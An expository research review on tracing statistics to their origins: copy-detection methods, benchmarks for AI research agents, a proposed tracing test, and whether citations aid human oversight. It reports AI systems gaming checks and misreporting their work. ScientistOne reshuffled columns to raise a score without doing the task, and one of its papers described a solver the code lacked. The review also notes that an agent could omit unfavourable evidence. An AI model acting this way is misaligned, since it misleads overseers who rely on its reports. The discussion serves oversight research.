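Bayes' rule turns this into a probability. One of the paper's tests assumed that a source is wrong 20% of the time, that each question has 100 possible wrong answers, and that a copier copies 80% of its entries. Two independent sources would then give the same wrong answer with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 100, or 0.0004. If one copies from the other, the probability is about 0.16, which is 400 times as high. Shared right answers have probabilities of 0.64 and 0.768, a ratio of only 1.2. With those settings, the formula becomes:

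```
odds of copying = starting odds
                  × 1.2 for each shared right answer
                  × 400 for each shared wrong answer
                  × 0.2 for each answer that differs
```

The test started from a 20% chance of copying. Three shared right answers raise that to 30%, while one shared wrong answer raises it to 99%. Simkin and Roychowdhury used similar reasoning when they treated repeated misprints as evidence of copied references.

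The method uses wrong answers to find the copiers, but identifying the wrong answers depends on discounting the copiers. Dong and colleagues solve this with a program that repeatedly estimates who copied from whom, gives probable copies less weight in the vote, and chooses the most likely answers. In the example, this corrects the entries for Dewitt and Halevy. The program also gets Carey's entry right once it gives more weight to sources that have been accurate elsewhere.

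The program can give less weight to a source that may be a copy. For example, if three sources agree, each pair has a 40% chance of dependence, and copiers copy 80% of their entries, the program counts the three sources as about 2.1 votes.

Dong and colleagues tried the method on 24,364 listings of computer science books from 877 online shops, which often disagreed about who wrote a book. They checked the results for 100 books against the covers. A majority vote got 71% right, allowing for copying raised that to 83%, and the full method, which also considered each shop's accuracy and similar spellings, reached 89%.

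A tracer can't easily use this method on one statistic, because the program needs many answers from the same two sources and two articles may share just one figure. The researchers looked for copying only between shops that had at least ten books in common. The 400 is also too high for mistakes that people are likely to make independently, such as repeating an outdated value or guessing a round number like 70%.

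Independent surveys rarely give exactly the same result. If 60% of a population holds an opinion, two separate surveys of 1,000 people each have about an 18% chance of giving the same whole-number percentage. So when several sources that claim to have done their own research all report 60%, a tracer should suspect that they share one survey.

### Sources that coordinate without copying

Neither approach works well when sources agree on a false claim in advance and then write separate reports. Metales and colleagues tested such pairs of sources using real articles. Showing phi4 one report per group reduced the share of lies it accepted only from 62% to 61%, because there were no copies to remove. A rule that required two separate groups accepted 99% of the lies.

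Dong and colleagues found a similar weakness in a simulation with 25 ordinary sources. Even 1,000 falsifiers couldn't make the program accept one false value if they copied all their other answers from one another. But six were enough if they copied only half of those answers and chose the rest at random, because they then looked independent.

Metales and colleagues suggest looking outside the text, at who owns the outlets, which agencies they credit and when they published. A tracer could also check funding and shared authors. These clues would help with honest dependence too, as in the four supportive papers on β amyloid that all came from one laboratory. But owners and funders don't always disclose their connections, and a shared owner doesn't prove that two newspapers coordinated a particular story.

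Independent sources can also be wrong for the same reason. The national surveys behind the World Bank's poverty figures collect their own data, so counting them separately is reasonable. But most measure poverty by household, so they can miss poor women who live in households that aren't counted as poor.

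## What would a fair test of source tracing measure?

A fair test would give an AI system a popular statistic and check every step of its trace, including its judgment of the original source. In August 2026, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues concluded in *Autonomous Research Agents* that no current benchmark for deep research agents checks the whole sequence of claim, citation, source passage and reliability of the source. They discuss only three benchmarks at that point, and newer ones have since narrowed the gap.

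### What the newer tests cover

The nearest existing test is CSEG-Bench, which Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) released in October in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*. Each of its 1,160 records contains a question, the pages a search returned and an answer with citations. A judge model runs up to six checks and stops at the first failure. The first three are whether the main claim has a relevant citation, whether at least two cited sources support it, and whether those sources rest on independent evidence. The judge then looks for conflicts between the sources and checks how the answer deals with them. If there is a conflict, the last check is whether the answer gave proper weight to each source's authority and date.

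The researchers had good reason to include independence. They examined 256 real answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant. All had passed a correctness check, but 33.2% cited several web addresses that led back to the same evidence.

CSEG-Bench tests the judges, though, not the agents that search. The pages are fixed, and the researchers rewrote the answers and sometimes added pages to produce the situations they needed. The judge also takes authority into account only when sources conflict. If every page repeats the same zombie statistic, there may be no conflict, so the statistic can get the top score unless the judge detects that the pages share an origin.

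In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) gave twelve models 100 invented claims, each with five pages that led back to one weak origin, such as an anonymous guess on a forum. For 96 of the claims, they also made a sound version backed by independent primary records. Seven models presented 29% to 96% of the weak claims as established. The other five did so at most 5% of the time and accepted 79% to 100% of the sound versions.

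In a second experiment, Jiao and colleagues wrote every page in the same neutral style and changed only which page cited which. GPT-5.5 accepted 4 of 100 claims that rested on one origin and 93 of 100 that rested on two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 53 of the one-origin claims and 62 of the two-origin claims, although it had accepted none of the weak claims in the main test. That earlier result apparently depended mostly on how the weak origins were written, and little on the citations. A tracing test therefore needs some weak origins that look respectable.

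Other benchmarks cover single steps. *SourceBench* (2026) scores the quality of the web pages that AI answers cite and favours pages that rely on primary sources. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sorts cited sources into six types, including "primary", and checks the answer's claims separately. But its fact-checkers mark a claim false only if they find clear evidence against it, so an unsourced figure that nobody has refuted would count as true.

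Ding and colleagues' conclusion therefore needs a small revision. Some tests now assess support, independence and authority together, but they supply the pages to the agent. No known benchmark both requires an agent to find the origin of a real statistic and scores each step of the search.

### DeepWeb-Bench

*DEEPWEB-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, May 2026) documents the sources of its answers unusually well for a test in which agents do their own searching. It has 100 tasks about different industries, each a table with eight questions about each of eight companies or products, for 6,400 cells in all. One question in eight asks for a number that a primary document gives directly. The rest mostly need calculations, forecasts, or a decision about whether a reliable number exists.

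Every reference answer comes with a list of sources, sorted into four levels.

| Level | Kind of source | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Official filings, regulators' publications and final rules | Company annual reports |
| T2 | Research firms and datasets with published methods | Gartner, the International Energy Agency |
| T3 | Established media and investment bank research | Reuters, Bloomberg |
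| T4 | Informal sources or ones that are hard to verify | Blogs, forum posts |

Another label records whether independent sources agree ("consistent") or disagree ("divergent"), or whether there is only one ("single"). For example, one cell is for the share of the carmaker BYD's operating profit that was exposed to new European Union tariffs. The reference answer multiplies about 45,000 cars by an average price of CNY 250,000, applies a 17% tariff and divides the result by a profit of CNY 26 billion, which gives about 7%. The answer is labeled "consistent", and its sources include the EU regulation and a Reuters article about the ruling. The article isn't independent evidence of the tariff, because it reports the EU's decision.

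The levels describe a source's standing, not whether the figure originated there. Japan's competition regulator would be T1 even for the phone-share figures it took from NTT Docomo's research institute. The agents have to list the pages they used, but the general scoring rules cover only the answer and its derivation, so an agent that copied the right number from a blog could get full marks.

The most useful cells for source tracing are those where the right answer is "not available". For example, Qualcomm doesn't publish the profit margin on its Cloud AI 100 chips. An agent gets 1 point for saying so and explaining why, half a point for giving a wide range with an estimation method, and nothing for giving a precise number. Few other tests reward an agent for reporting that a figure has no source.

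GPT-5.5 scored highest of the nine models, at 33.4%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 31.8%. The average was 27.2%. Even on numbers that primary documents give directly, the models averaged only 32.8%. Two annotators sorted 500 failed cells by cause.

| Cause of failure | Four best models | Other five models |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a precise number when the evidence supported only a range or nothing | 22% | 38% |
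| Chose between conflicting sources without saying so | 18% | 14% |
| Found the right inputs but combined them wrongly | 31% | 24% |
| Answered for the wrong scope | 15% | 12% |
| Didn't find an available authoritative source | 14% | 12% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that finding sources isn't the main difficulty. That seems right for their tasks, although chatbots answering news questions had more trouble finding the right document than reading it. The time limit may also explain some of the low scores. Agents had 30 minutes and 200 tool calls for 64 cells, or about 28 seconds and three calls per cell, and any cell they didn't reach scored zero. The averages are low enough to suggest that many cells scored zero, because the default rules for precise answers give half a point to a wrong number with the right sign.

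In one of the paper's own examples, on BYD's gross profit per car, the inputs don't produce the reference answer. Car revenue of CNY 602 billion, a margin of 20.2% and 4.27 million deliveries give about CNY 28,500 per car, but the reference answer is CNY 38,200, with a range of 35,000 to 42,000. GPT-5.5 lost half a point for using the company's total revenue of CNY 777 billion instead, even though that gives about CNY 36,800, which is within the range. The mistake may be in the printed inputs rather than the answer key, but somebody should have repeated the calculation.

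### How errors multiply

Even a small error rate per hop matters in a long trace. If an agent gets each hop right with probability p, regardless of the earlier hops, it gets all n hops right with probability pⁿ.

| Success per hop | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 5 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 86% | 77% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 73% | 59% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 51% | 33% |

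To complete 90% of five-hop traces, an agent would need to get about 98% of single hops right.

The same thing happens when one citation has to pass several checks. In *LegalCiteTrust*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) scored citations in Chinese legal reports on whether the source exists, whether the report describes it faithfully and whether it supports the claim, then multiplied the three scores for each citation. Alibaba's Qwen deep research agent averaged 0.86, 0.92 and 0.89 on the three checks, but its combined score was 0.72. Multiplying the three averages gives 0.70, so treating the checks as independent works fairly well there.

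It probably works less well for hops, partly because an agent doesn't have to follow every link. It may guess that a figure comes from a government survey, search for the survey and open it directly. If the agent otherwise has to follow five hops, with a 90% chance of success on each, it completes all five about 59% of the time. If guessing works half the time, the agent reaches the origin in 50% + 50% × 59%, or about 80%, of cases.

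Errors also tend to cluster in the same chains. Suppose half of all chains consist of clear links that the agent always follows correctly, and the other half consist of vague credits that it follows correctly 80% of the time. The average success rate per hop is still 90%, but the mistakes are concentrated in the hard chains. The agent therefore completes 66% of five-hop chains, rather than the 59% expected if every hop had a 90% chance of success.

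An agent can also correct an earlier mistake. If it opens the wrong report, it may notice that the figure isn't there and go back. If it corrects half of its errors this way, its success rate per hop rises from 90% to 95%, and its success rate over five hops rises from 59% to 77%.

Other factors make the simple formula too optimistic. Later hops, for example, often lead to older documents, which are harder to find. GPT-5.6-sol got 67% of the five-hop questions described earlier right. If its success rate were the same at every hop, that rate would be about 92%, and the model would get about 85% of two-hop questions right, but it got all of them right. A test should therefore measure success on chains of different lengths, because single-hop scores can't reliably predict it.

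### When the answer is already online

The main threat to a fair test is that an agent can find and copy someone else's trace, as it could for most of the famous zombie statistics.

Jiao and colleagues measured the effect of a debunking page using 20 real cases of circular reporting, including the Brazilian aardvark. When GPT-4o-mini saw only pages repeating the claims, it presented 12 of the 20 as established. When the researchers added a page to each case explaining where the claim came from, it presented only one as established. Claude Opus 4.8 presented one claim as established without the added page and none with it. In three cases, however, it recalled the debunking without being shown it, so leaving a page out of the search results doesn't guarantee that a model lacks the information.

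Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied the same problem in medical exams. Search-time contamination happens when an agent finds material from the test itself while searching for evidence. They distinguished three levels: finding a page that hosts the test, finding a question's text or source without the answer, and finding the question with its answer.

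Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments on six sets of questions with Tongyi Deep Research, whose searches they could inspect. In MedMCQA, which comes from Indian entrance exams, the agent found the answer online for 24% of the questions. Its provisional answers were right 19% of the time at the step where it found the leaked answer and 79% at the next step. Part of that increase may come from the agent giving an answer where it previously had none, because they counted a step with no answer as wrong.

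They estimate that contamination raised scores by up to 4%. This number appears to come from a set of 149 difficult questions, where the agent scored 24.8% overall but 20.8% on questions with no sign of contamination. The comparison assumes that questions with and without signs of contamination were equally hard. The agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions, so copied answers can't account for the whole difference.

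Leaks also don't always change the score much. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions. It got 99% right with search and 97% without it, so the leak would have been hard to detect from the score, even though the test no longer measured research.

Wang and colleagues recommend giving every agent the same closed collection of pages, publishing complete search records and restricting access to the test questions. All three would help in a test of source tracing, but a leak has to be redefined as a page where someone has already traced the figure. Finding the article behind a question, which counts as contamination in a medical exam, is the task in a tracing test.

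### A proposed test

Nobody has built or run the test proposed here. It would use 200 figures covering all four ways a trace can end.

| How the trace ends | Figures | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| At an original source that supports the figure | 80 | Name the source and confirm the claim |
| At an original source with a different number or meaning | 40 | Name the source and explain the change |
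| In a loop | 40 | List the documents in the loop |
| At a document with no source or a lost one | 40 | Name the last document and explain why the search stopped |

The 80 sound figures are controls. They should resemble the others, with similarly round percentages, obscure origins and numbers of hops, so that a system can't succeed by distrusting anything that looks like a zombie statistic.

Forty figures per group is enough to detect large differences but not small ones. A score of 70% on 40 figures has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

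Most of the figures should be ones that nobody has publicly investigated. Before the test, each model would try to name the figures' origins without searching, and the organisers would separately report any it recognised. Jiao and colleagues ran a similar check, asking 19 models their 100 questions without giving them any pages. They got 11 apparent matches in 1,900 answers, mostly coincidences. Testing the models on a small extra group of famous statistics, with and without the debunking articles, would show how much copying from those articles helps. Outside a test, finding a good debunking article is a sensible way to work.

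Real loops may be the hardest to collect. Wikipedia's edit histories can supply some, because they show when each claim appeared and what it cited. In ten of Jiao and colleagues' cases, an archived edit without a source came before all the pages that repeated the claim, and in six of those cases the article later cited those pages. If there still weren't enough loops, the organisers could add invented pages to the collection. They would have to hide these pages as carefully as CSEG-Bench does, by matching them to the style of the real ones, placing them at random and adding the same number for every type of question.

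#### Reference traces and archived pages

Two experts would trace each figure separately. They would record every document they opened, the source credits they followed, any change in the figure's meaning and the time they took. A third expert would settle disagreements and repeat the calculations, to avoid mistakes like the one in the BYD example. Some figures have more than one valid route to the same source, so the reference answer should include all the routes the experts find. If an agent finds an earlier source that the experts missed, they should check it and correct the reference answer.

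The agents would then search an archived collection containing those documents, old versions of web pages and many irrelevant pages with the same numbers. Everyone would get the same collection and search tool. Organisers would remove any page that explains how to trace the statistic. A closed archive would also let them prove that "no source" is the correct answer, because they know what the archive contains.

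The archive would make the task easier in some ways, since every document opens and the archive contains every findable origin. The organisers could repeat a few dozen traces on the live web to see how much performance drops.

#### Four separate scores

The first score is the share of existing origins that the agent finds. An origin should count as found only if the agent has both named the right document and opened it. When Jiao and colleagues ran an open-source research agent, the weak origin's name appeared in all 120 reports, but the agent never retrieved the origin itself.

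The second is the share of hops in the reference trace that the agent reports correctly, and the number of false hops it adds. The third is how often it identifies a change of meaning, including where the change happened and which part of the binding it affected. The fourth is how often it wrongly declares an existing source missing. The test should separately count how often the agent names an origin for a figure that has none.

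The invented charity example shows why these scores should stay separate. Its reference trace has five hops, including the two that form the loop.

| What the agent does | Origin found | Hops correct | Change identified | Source wrongly declared missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches directly for the survey and compares it with the article | Yes | 0 of 5 | Yes | No |
| Stops at the loop between the web page and Report A | No | 3 of 5 | No | Yes |
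| Follows Report B to the survey and reports that the 60% is confirmed | Yes | 3 of 5 | No | No |

The agent in the first row gives the reader the best answer but has the worst score for hops. That score is mainly useful for finding out why a trace failed. Zhu and colleagues kept a similar record in NumTrace, noting the first stage at which an agent's output differed from the reference answer. Hirsch and colleagues also scored each part of a research system separately.

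A single combined score would hide these differences and could reward an agent for doing very little. In LegalCiteTrust, the legal AI system Farui scored highest for trustworthy citations, at 0.91, but it covered only 40% of the required material and supplied almost no legal evidence. A report with no citations automatically scored 1.0 for trustworthiness.

A program could check most documents and hops, but people would have to judge at least a sample of the changes in meaning. Clear instructions can make their judgements more consistent. When Wilde and colleagues refined their guidelines for classifying sources, agreement between experts rose from 0.74 to 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect. *CompareDR* (2026) has another useful rule, which is that judges decide separately whether the cited source supports a claim and whether the claim is true. Evidence from elsewhere can't make up for a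 cited source that doesn't support the claim.

#### People and costs

Without a human baseline, nobody would know whether finding 60% of the origins was a poor result or better than most professionals manage. Librarians and fact-checkers who hadn't worked on the reference traces should attempt the same figures with the same archive, perhaps with two hours per figure. A former UN statistician spent about a month on the poverty figure, so a time limit would lower people's scores on the hardest items. The organisers should record whether each person gave up or ran out of time.

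The cost of a system should include its failures. If each trace costs $0.40 and half are correct, the cost per correct trace is $0.80. A better system that costs $1.50 per trace and gets 90% right costs about $1.67 per correct trace, but it produces far fewer wrong traces for someone to find and fix. Jiao and colleagues spent roughly $1 to $10 per model on about 300 answers, or at most a few cents each. But they supplied five short pages for every question, and an agent that has to find and read old reports will cost considerably more.

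## Does source tracing help people oversee AI systems?

Source tracing gives people something they can check, but in most experiments people accepted an AI system's citations without looking at them. No known study has measured how many errors people catch when they have a complete trace of an AI system's claims. The evidence instead comes from studies of ordinary citations and from systems that keep records of their own work.

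Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI work that is too long or difficult for people to check unaided. Companies train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and according to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), those ratings may become unreliable as models begin to surpass their raters. Proposed remedies include AI critics, which look for faults in another model's work, and debate, in which two models argue for different answers before a judge. Source tracing could support both by letting a critic or debater show exactly where a chain of citations fails.

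### Why checking a few links might be enough

Suppose an AI agent writes a market report with 200 factual claims, each three links away from the original data. Redoing the research might take a person weeks. But if the report's recommendation depends on only five of the claims, the person can check the 15 links behind them in two and a half hours, at ten minutes per link.

Random checks can also show whether a report is generally careless. If 10% of the links are bad, someone who checks 20 has about an 88% chance of finding at least one bad link. If they recognise only half of the bad links they look at, the chance falls to 64%. Random checks are unlikely to find a single crucial error, though. If one link in 600 is wrong, checking 20 will find it about 3% of the time.

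All of this assumes that the record is complete. If the agent found a study that contradicts its recommendation and left it out, every remaining link may still be sound. The links also have to be easy to check, which they aren't when the source is behind a paywall or in a footnote in another language, as the credit for the Japanese phone figures is. And the checker must not share the writer's errors. A second copy of the same model may have learned the same zombie statistic in training, and a person may have heard it for years.

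### Quotations as evidence

In December 2021 Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI released *WebGPT*, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and collected quotations to support its answers. The quotations let raters judge the accuracy of the answers without doing their own research. They preferred the model's answers to those written by people 56% of the time. But the researchers warned that such training rewards a model for choosing sources that raters find convincing, even if those sources don't fairly represent the evidence.

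The next year, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues at DeepMind described GopherCite, a model that backed its answers with exact quotations from web pages, in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. Raters judged 80% of its answers to a set of factual questions to be high quality, and 90% when it declined to answer the third of the questions where its confidence was lowest. But a well-supported answer could still be false. For example, the model could answer that Red Bull gives you wings and quote the company's slogan as evidence.

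*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debates in which two models argued for different answers to a question about a story. The models could read the story, but the judge couldn't. A program marked which of the debaters' quotations matched the text exactly. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no debate to read. Debate partly makes up for incomplete records, since each side has a reason to supply what the other left out. But both debaters had all the evidence in one story, which is rarely the case for a popular statistic.

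### Do citations help people catch errors?

*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports a preregistered, randomised experiment on a large sample representative of the US population. Links and citations raised participants' trust in AI search, even when the links were wrong or invented.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people put their own questions to GPT-4 in March 2024. Each person saw answers with zero, one or five citations. After GPT-4 answered, the researchers' website searched Google for pages that matched the answer and added them as citations. For some participants, it instead used links from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Citations increased trust even when the links were random, though participants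 trusted random links less than relevant ones.

Participants checked the citations on only 9.8% of the answers that had them, and just holding the mouse over a citation number to see its web address counted as a check. They gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked, perhaps because they found problems, but people who already doubted an answer were probably also more likely to check it. They earned two dollars for rating ten answers, so they had little reason to be careful. The study also measured only how much participants trusted the answers, so it can't show whether they caught mistakes.

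*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found similar habits. ChatGPT's users, who were the most diligent, hovered over references about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time. Participants were mostly satisfied, even with systems whose references were less accurate.

*Show me the evidence* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that looks more encouraging, in which people relied less on wrong answers when the answers listed sources. But they opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time, and the experimenters had picked the sources for their quality, so the benefit may have come more from the sources' reputation than from their contents. The same benefit might not appear when an AI system cites whatever it finds.

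People who do check may check badly. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, yet many still relied too much on the chatbot. Some of those who trusted it most used the same chatbot to verify its answers. Participants mainly judged an answer by whether several sources agreed, which doesn't work when the sources are copies of each other. Models can also mistake copied sources for independent confirmation.

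A prominent wrong answer can mislead people even when better pages are one click away. In *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), people did worse on health questions when the AI summary shown with their search results was wrong. They opened few pages, but this may be partly because the questions needed only a yes or no, which people could often get from the search results.

The best evidence that tracing could help comes from Google DeepMind. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that people checked facts in AI output more accurately when they had an AI assistant. They relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its own verdict, confidence and explanation, but trusted it more appropriately when it displayed only search results and evidence. A tracing tool should therefore probably show readers the relevant passages and let them reach their own verdict. The participants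 had been asked to check facts, whereas most chatbot users only want an answer, so the same display might help the general public less.

### Numbers tied to experiment logs

An AI system can make its work easier to check by recording the evidence for each claim as it writes. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that designs computing experiments, runs them and writes papers about them. The system uses different evidence rules for four kinds of claim.

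| Claim in the paper | What it must lead back to |
|---|---|
| What another paper found | A real publication that fits the description |
| A number | A recorded output, such as a line in an experiment log |
| How the method works | The code that carries it out |
| A conclusion | Other supported claims, through reasoning that someone can verify |

When the system writes a sentence with a number from an experiment, it tags the sentence with a line in the log. A program then compares the number in the sentence with the one in the log and accepts a difference of up to 5%. In 15 papers, 627 of 639 numbers (98.1%) passed. Most of the 12 failures were mistakes by the program, such as treating the "80GB" in a description of a computer chip as a result. The system also uses this program to correct its drafts, which may partly explain the high pass rate.

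Naming the line a number came from is much stronger evidence than finding the same digits somewhere in the files, but it still checks only the number, not what the number refers to. Meng and colleagues also audited papers by four other AI research systems. One paper reported a score of 25.39, but the program submitted with it had scored 22.79. The higher score was in the system's records but belonged to a different version of the program, so a reader who traced it would have found a real experimental result.

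Even a log entry for the right program doesn't show that the experiment was sound. One task was to rearrange a table so that a language model could reuse more of the text it had already processed. In one run, ScientistOne wrote a program that reordered the columns differently in different blocks of rows, then put the original headings back. This raised the score but left values under the wrong headings. The scoring program didn't detect this because it counted rows and characters without checking whether each value was still in its column. The log and the paper could both report that score correctly even though the program hadn't done the task. Five AI judges checked this run for broken rules, and only one flagged it.

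In another run, the system's paper described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" that used a language model to guide its search. The code was an ordinary routing program that never called a language model. A separate comparison of the paper with the code caught the mismatch, but checking the numbers would not have.

Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't cover scientific correctness. An automated reviewer rejected 9 of the 15 ScientistOne papers, even though nearly all their numbers were traceable. The reviewer's most frequent complaints across all five systems included missing comparisons with published methods. A missing comparison has no log entry, so nobody can find it by following links from the paper.

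### Teaching a grader to check sources

People could leave more routine checking to an AI grader if it didn't mistake a long list of citations for good evidence. *DUET* tries to train such a grader alongside the agent it grades. In one test, the agent answers financial questions using web research and the grader scores the answers. After each round, a third agent rewrites the instructions for one of the two, but the underlying model stays the same.

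The grader started without instructions. By the end, it had instructions to open the pages that the first agent had retrieved, look for each important figure in them and recalculate any derived numbers. It was not allowed to fill gaps from its own memory, and it had to mark an answer down for citing a source that the agent had never retrieved. The penalty was smaller if the agent had cited the right company filing but the filing's text hadn't loaded properly.

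The researchers tested the grader on 78 pairs of answers in which the worse answer had more citations. The grader scored each answer separately. It got full credit for scoring the better answer higher and half credit for a tie, so guessing would average 50%. Training raised its result from 67.9% to 75.0%. When training began with deliberately bad instructions instead of none, the result rose only from 68.0% to 68.8%. The experiments don't show how much of the improvement came from the rules about sources.

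Claude Opus 4.8 wrote, graded and rewrote the answers, and another AI system, rather than a person, decided which answer in each pair was better. A grader built on the same model as the writer is likely to miss some of the writer's errors, and agreement with an AI judge might not reveal the missed errors.

### Was the cited evidence the evidence used?

A page can support a claim without being the reason the model made it. For example, a model might recall a figure from its training and then cite a retrieved page that gives the same figure. Someone who only wants to know whether the figure is right can still judge the page for themselves. The difference matters more to someone who wants to know why the model gave that figure, because correcting the cited page might not change the answer.

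Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often models answer from memory instead of using the passages they retrieve. They took a fact that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it in the passages with a false version and asked the question again. A model that gave the false version had used the passages, while one that repeated the original fact had answered from memory.

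Across six small open-weight models, 1.2% to 15.7% of classifiable answers came from memory. The rate depended heavily on how implausible the change to the source was. For one model, it was 4.6% when a date was moved by two to five years and 16.3% when it was moved by 120 to 200 years. The four larger models attached citations to 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as they did for other claims. The largest model sometimes gave the false version, then the correct one, and objected that the source looked wrong.

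Abbas and colleagues also tried a standard automated check of whether a passage supports a claim, but it couldn't tell which answers came from memory. They argue that no such check could, because a model answering from memory chooses a citation that agrees with its answer. This argument is convincing for ordinary use, but in their test they had removed the original fact from every passage, so the citations contradicted the claims and a good checker should have detected this. The result is therefore as much evidence about the checker as about the citations.

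In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) removed one retrieved document at a time to see whether the answer changed. In their example, a small model correctly answered that the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality and cited the right two articles. However, their test rated one of those articles as having little influence and seven uncited ones as influential.

This example is weaker evidence than it sounds. Their influence score runs from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.97 across the ten documents, so even the cited article with "weak" influence must have scored at least 0.65. Removing almost any document changed most of the wording, which may only mean the model's wording was unstable. They also switched this test off for their main run of 7,405 questions, so they have no estimate of how common the problem is.

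Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide firmer evidence in *OmniTrace*. They asked models to cite the parts of a document, recording or video used in their answers, then hid those parts and measured how much less likely the model's own answer became. They did the same with parts chosen using the model's attention weights, which show how strongly it draws on each part of the input as it writes.

For audio, hiding the parts chosen from Qwen2.5-Omni's attention weights had 3.1 times the effect of hiding the parts it cited. The ratio was 1.7 for documents, and there was no real difference for video. Of 120 audio answers that cited a time span, 32 merely repeated the example from the instructions. For MiniCPM-o, however, the cited parts of documents and videos mattered more than the parts chosen from attention weights. How far a model's citations reflect what it used therefore depends on the model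 and the material. Outsiders can't run this test on commercial models whose attention weights they can't see.

### A public tracing system

These systems keep records only of their own work. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes a public system in which anyone could tap a claim in an article, social media post or AI answer and see where it came from. It would have five layers:

1. Programs split documents into single claims and label each one as new or borrowed, and as fact or opinion.
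2. They follow each claim's citations and estimate likely links where the writer gave no credit.
3. They score the reliability of the sources, looking for circular citations and allowing for conflicts of interest.
4. Public databases store the results, and people can endorse or dispute individual links.
5. Readers and other programs get access to the whole trail.

Forethought, a research organisation, sees "no obvious technical blocker" to building this. That seems right for a prototype, since researchers have already built versions of several of the layers. Making it reliable is harder because the second layer has to find uncredited links, and the method Metales and colleagues tested missed most real articles that shared a source but added their own details. Forethought also worries that errors would accumulate as models build on each other's output, and these errors would multiply over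 long chains.

Checking everything a person reads would be expensive. For a related tool that would flag misleading language and misused citations, Forethought assumed five model calls per sentence, or 3 million tokens for an hour's reading. At December 2025 prices, that would have cost at least $1 and perhaps hundreds of dollars. Popular statistics are better worth checking than most text, because thousands of people read the same figure and it only has to be traced once.

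Adoption may be the biggest obstacle. Forethought asks whether enough people would care, and the experiments with citations suggest that most wouldn't look. Forethought also expects the system to be most useful once it is large, which makes it hard to learn from early versions. One suggestion is to start with specialist users, such as scientists who want to know which published claims are robust. Specialists could also correct a figure before it reaches readers who would never open a trace. And if the system gave little weight to AI answers without sources, companies would have a reason to include sources.

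The reliability scores need particular care. Forethought recognises that judging credibility is subjective, and Jain and colleagues' results suggest that readers may rely on the score and ignore the evidence behind it.

### Claims that tracing can't check

Tracing works best for claims about something already measured or recorded, and less well for forecasts. Suppose a report predicts that a market will reach $50 billion by 2030. A tracer may find the consulting firm that made the forecast, confirm that it assumed growth of 20% a year and repeat the calculation, but none of that shows that the market will grow that fast. The firm's record on earlier forecasts would be more useful for judging the forecast.

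Source tracing can't settle value judgements either. A trace can establish how many lives a drug saves and what it costs, but people still have to decide how much a health service should pay for it. Meng and colleagues also leave out qualitative observations and theoretical properties, because checking them takes expertise or subjective judgement.

A trace also can't show what a model is aiming for. An agent could recommend one supplier over another using only accurate, soundly cited figures, and leave out everything that favoured the other supplier. A record of every page it opened might show that it had seen the missing figures, but it could have left them out for an innocent reason, such as lack of space. If a model describes its own aims, there may be no earlier document to check the description against. Researchers would have to observe the model in many different situations, including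 ones where its apparent aims conflict with its instructions, or study its internal workings.
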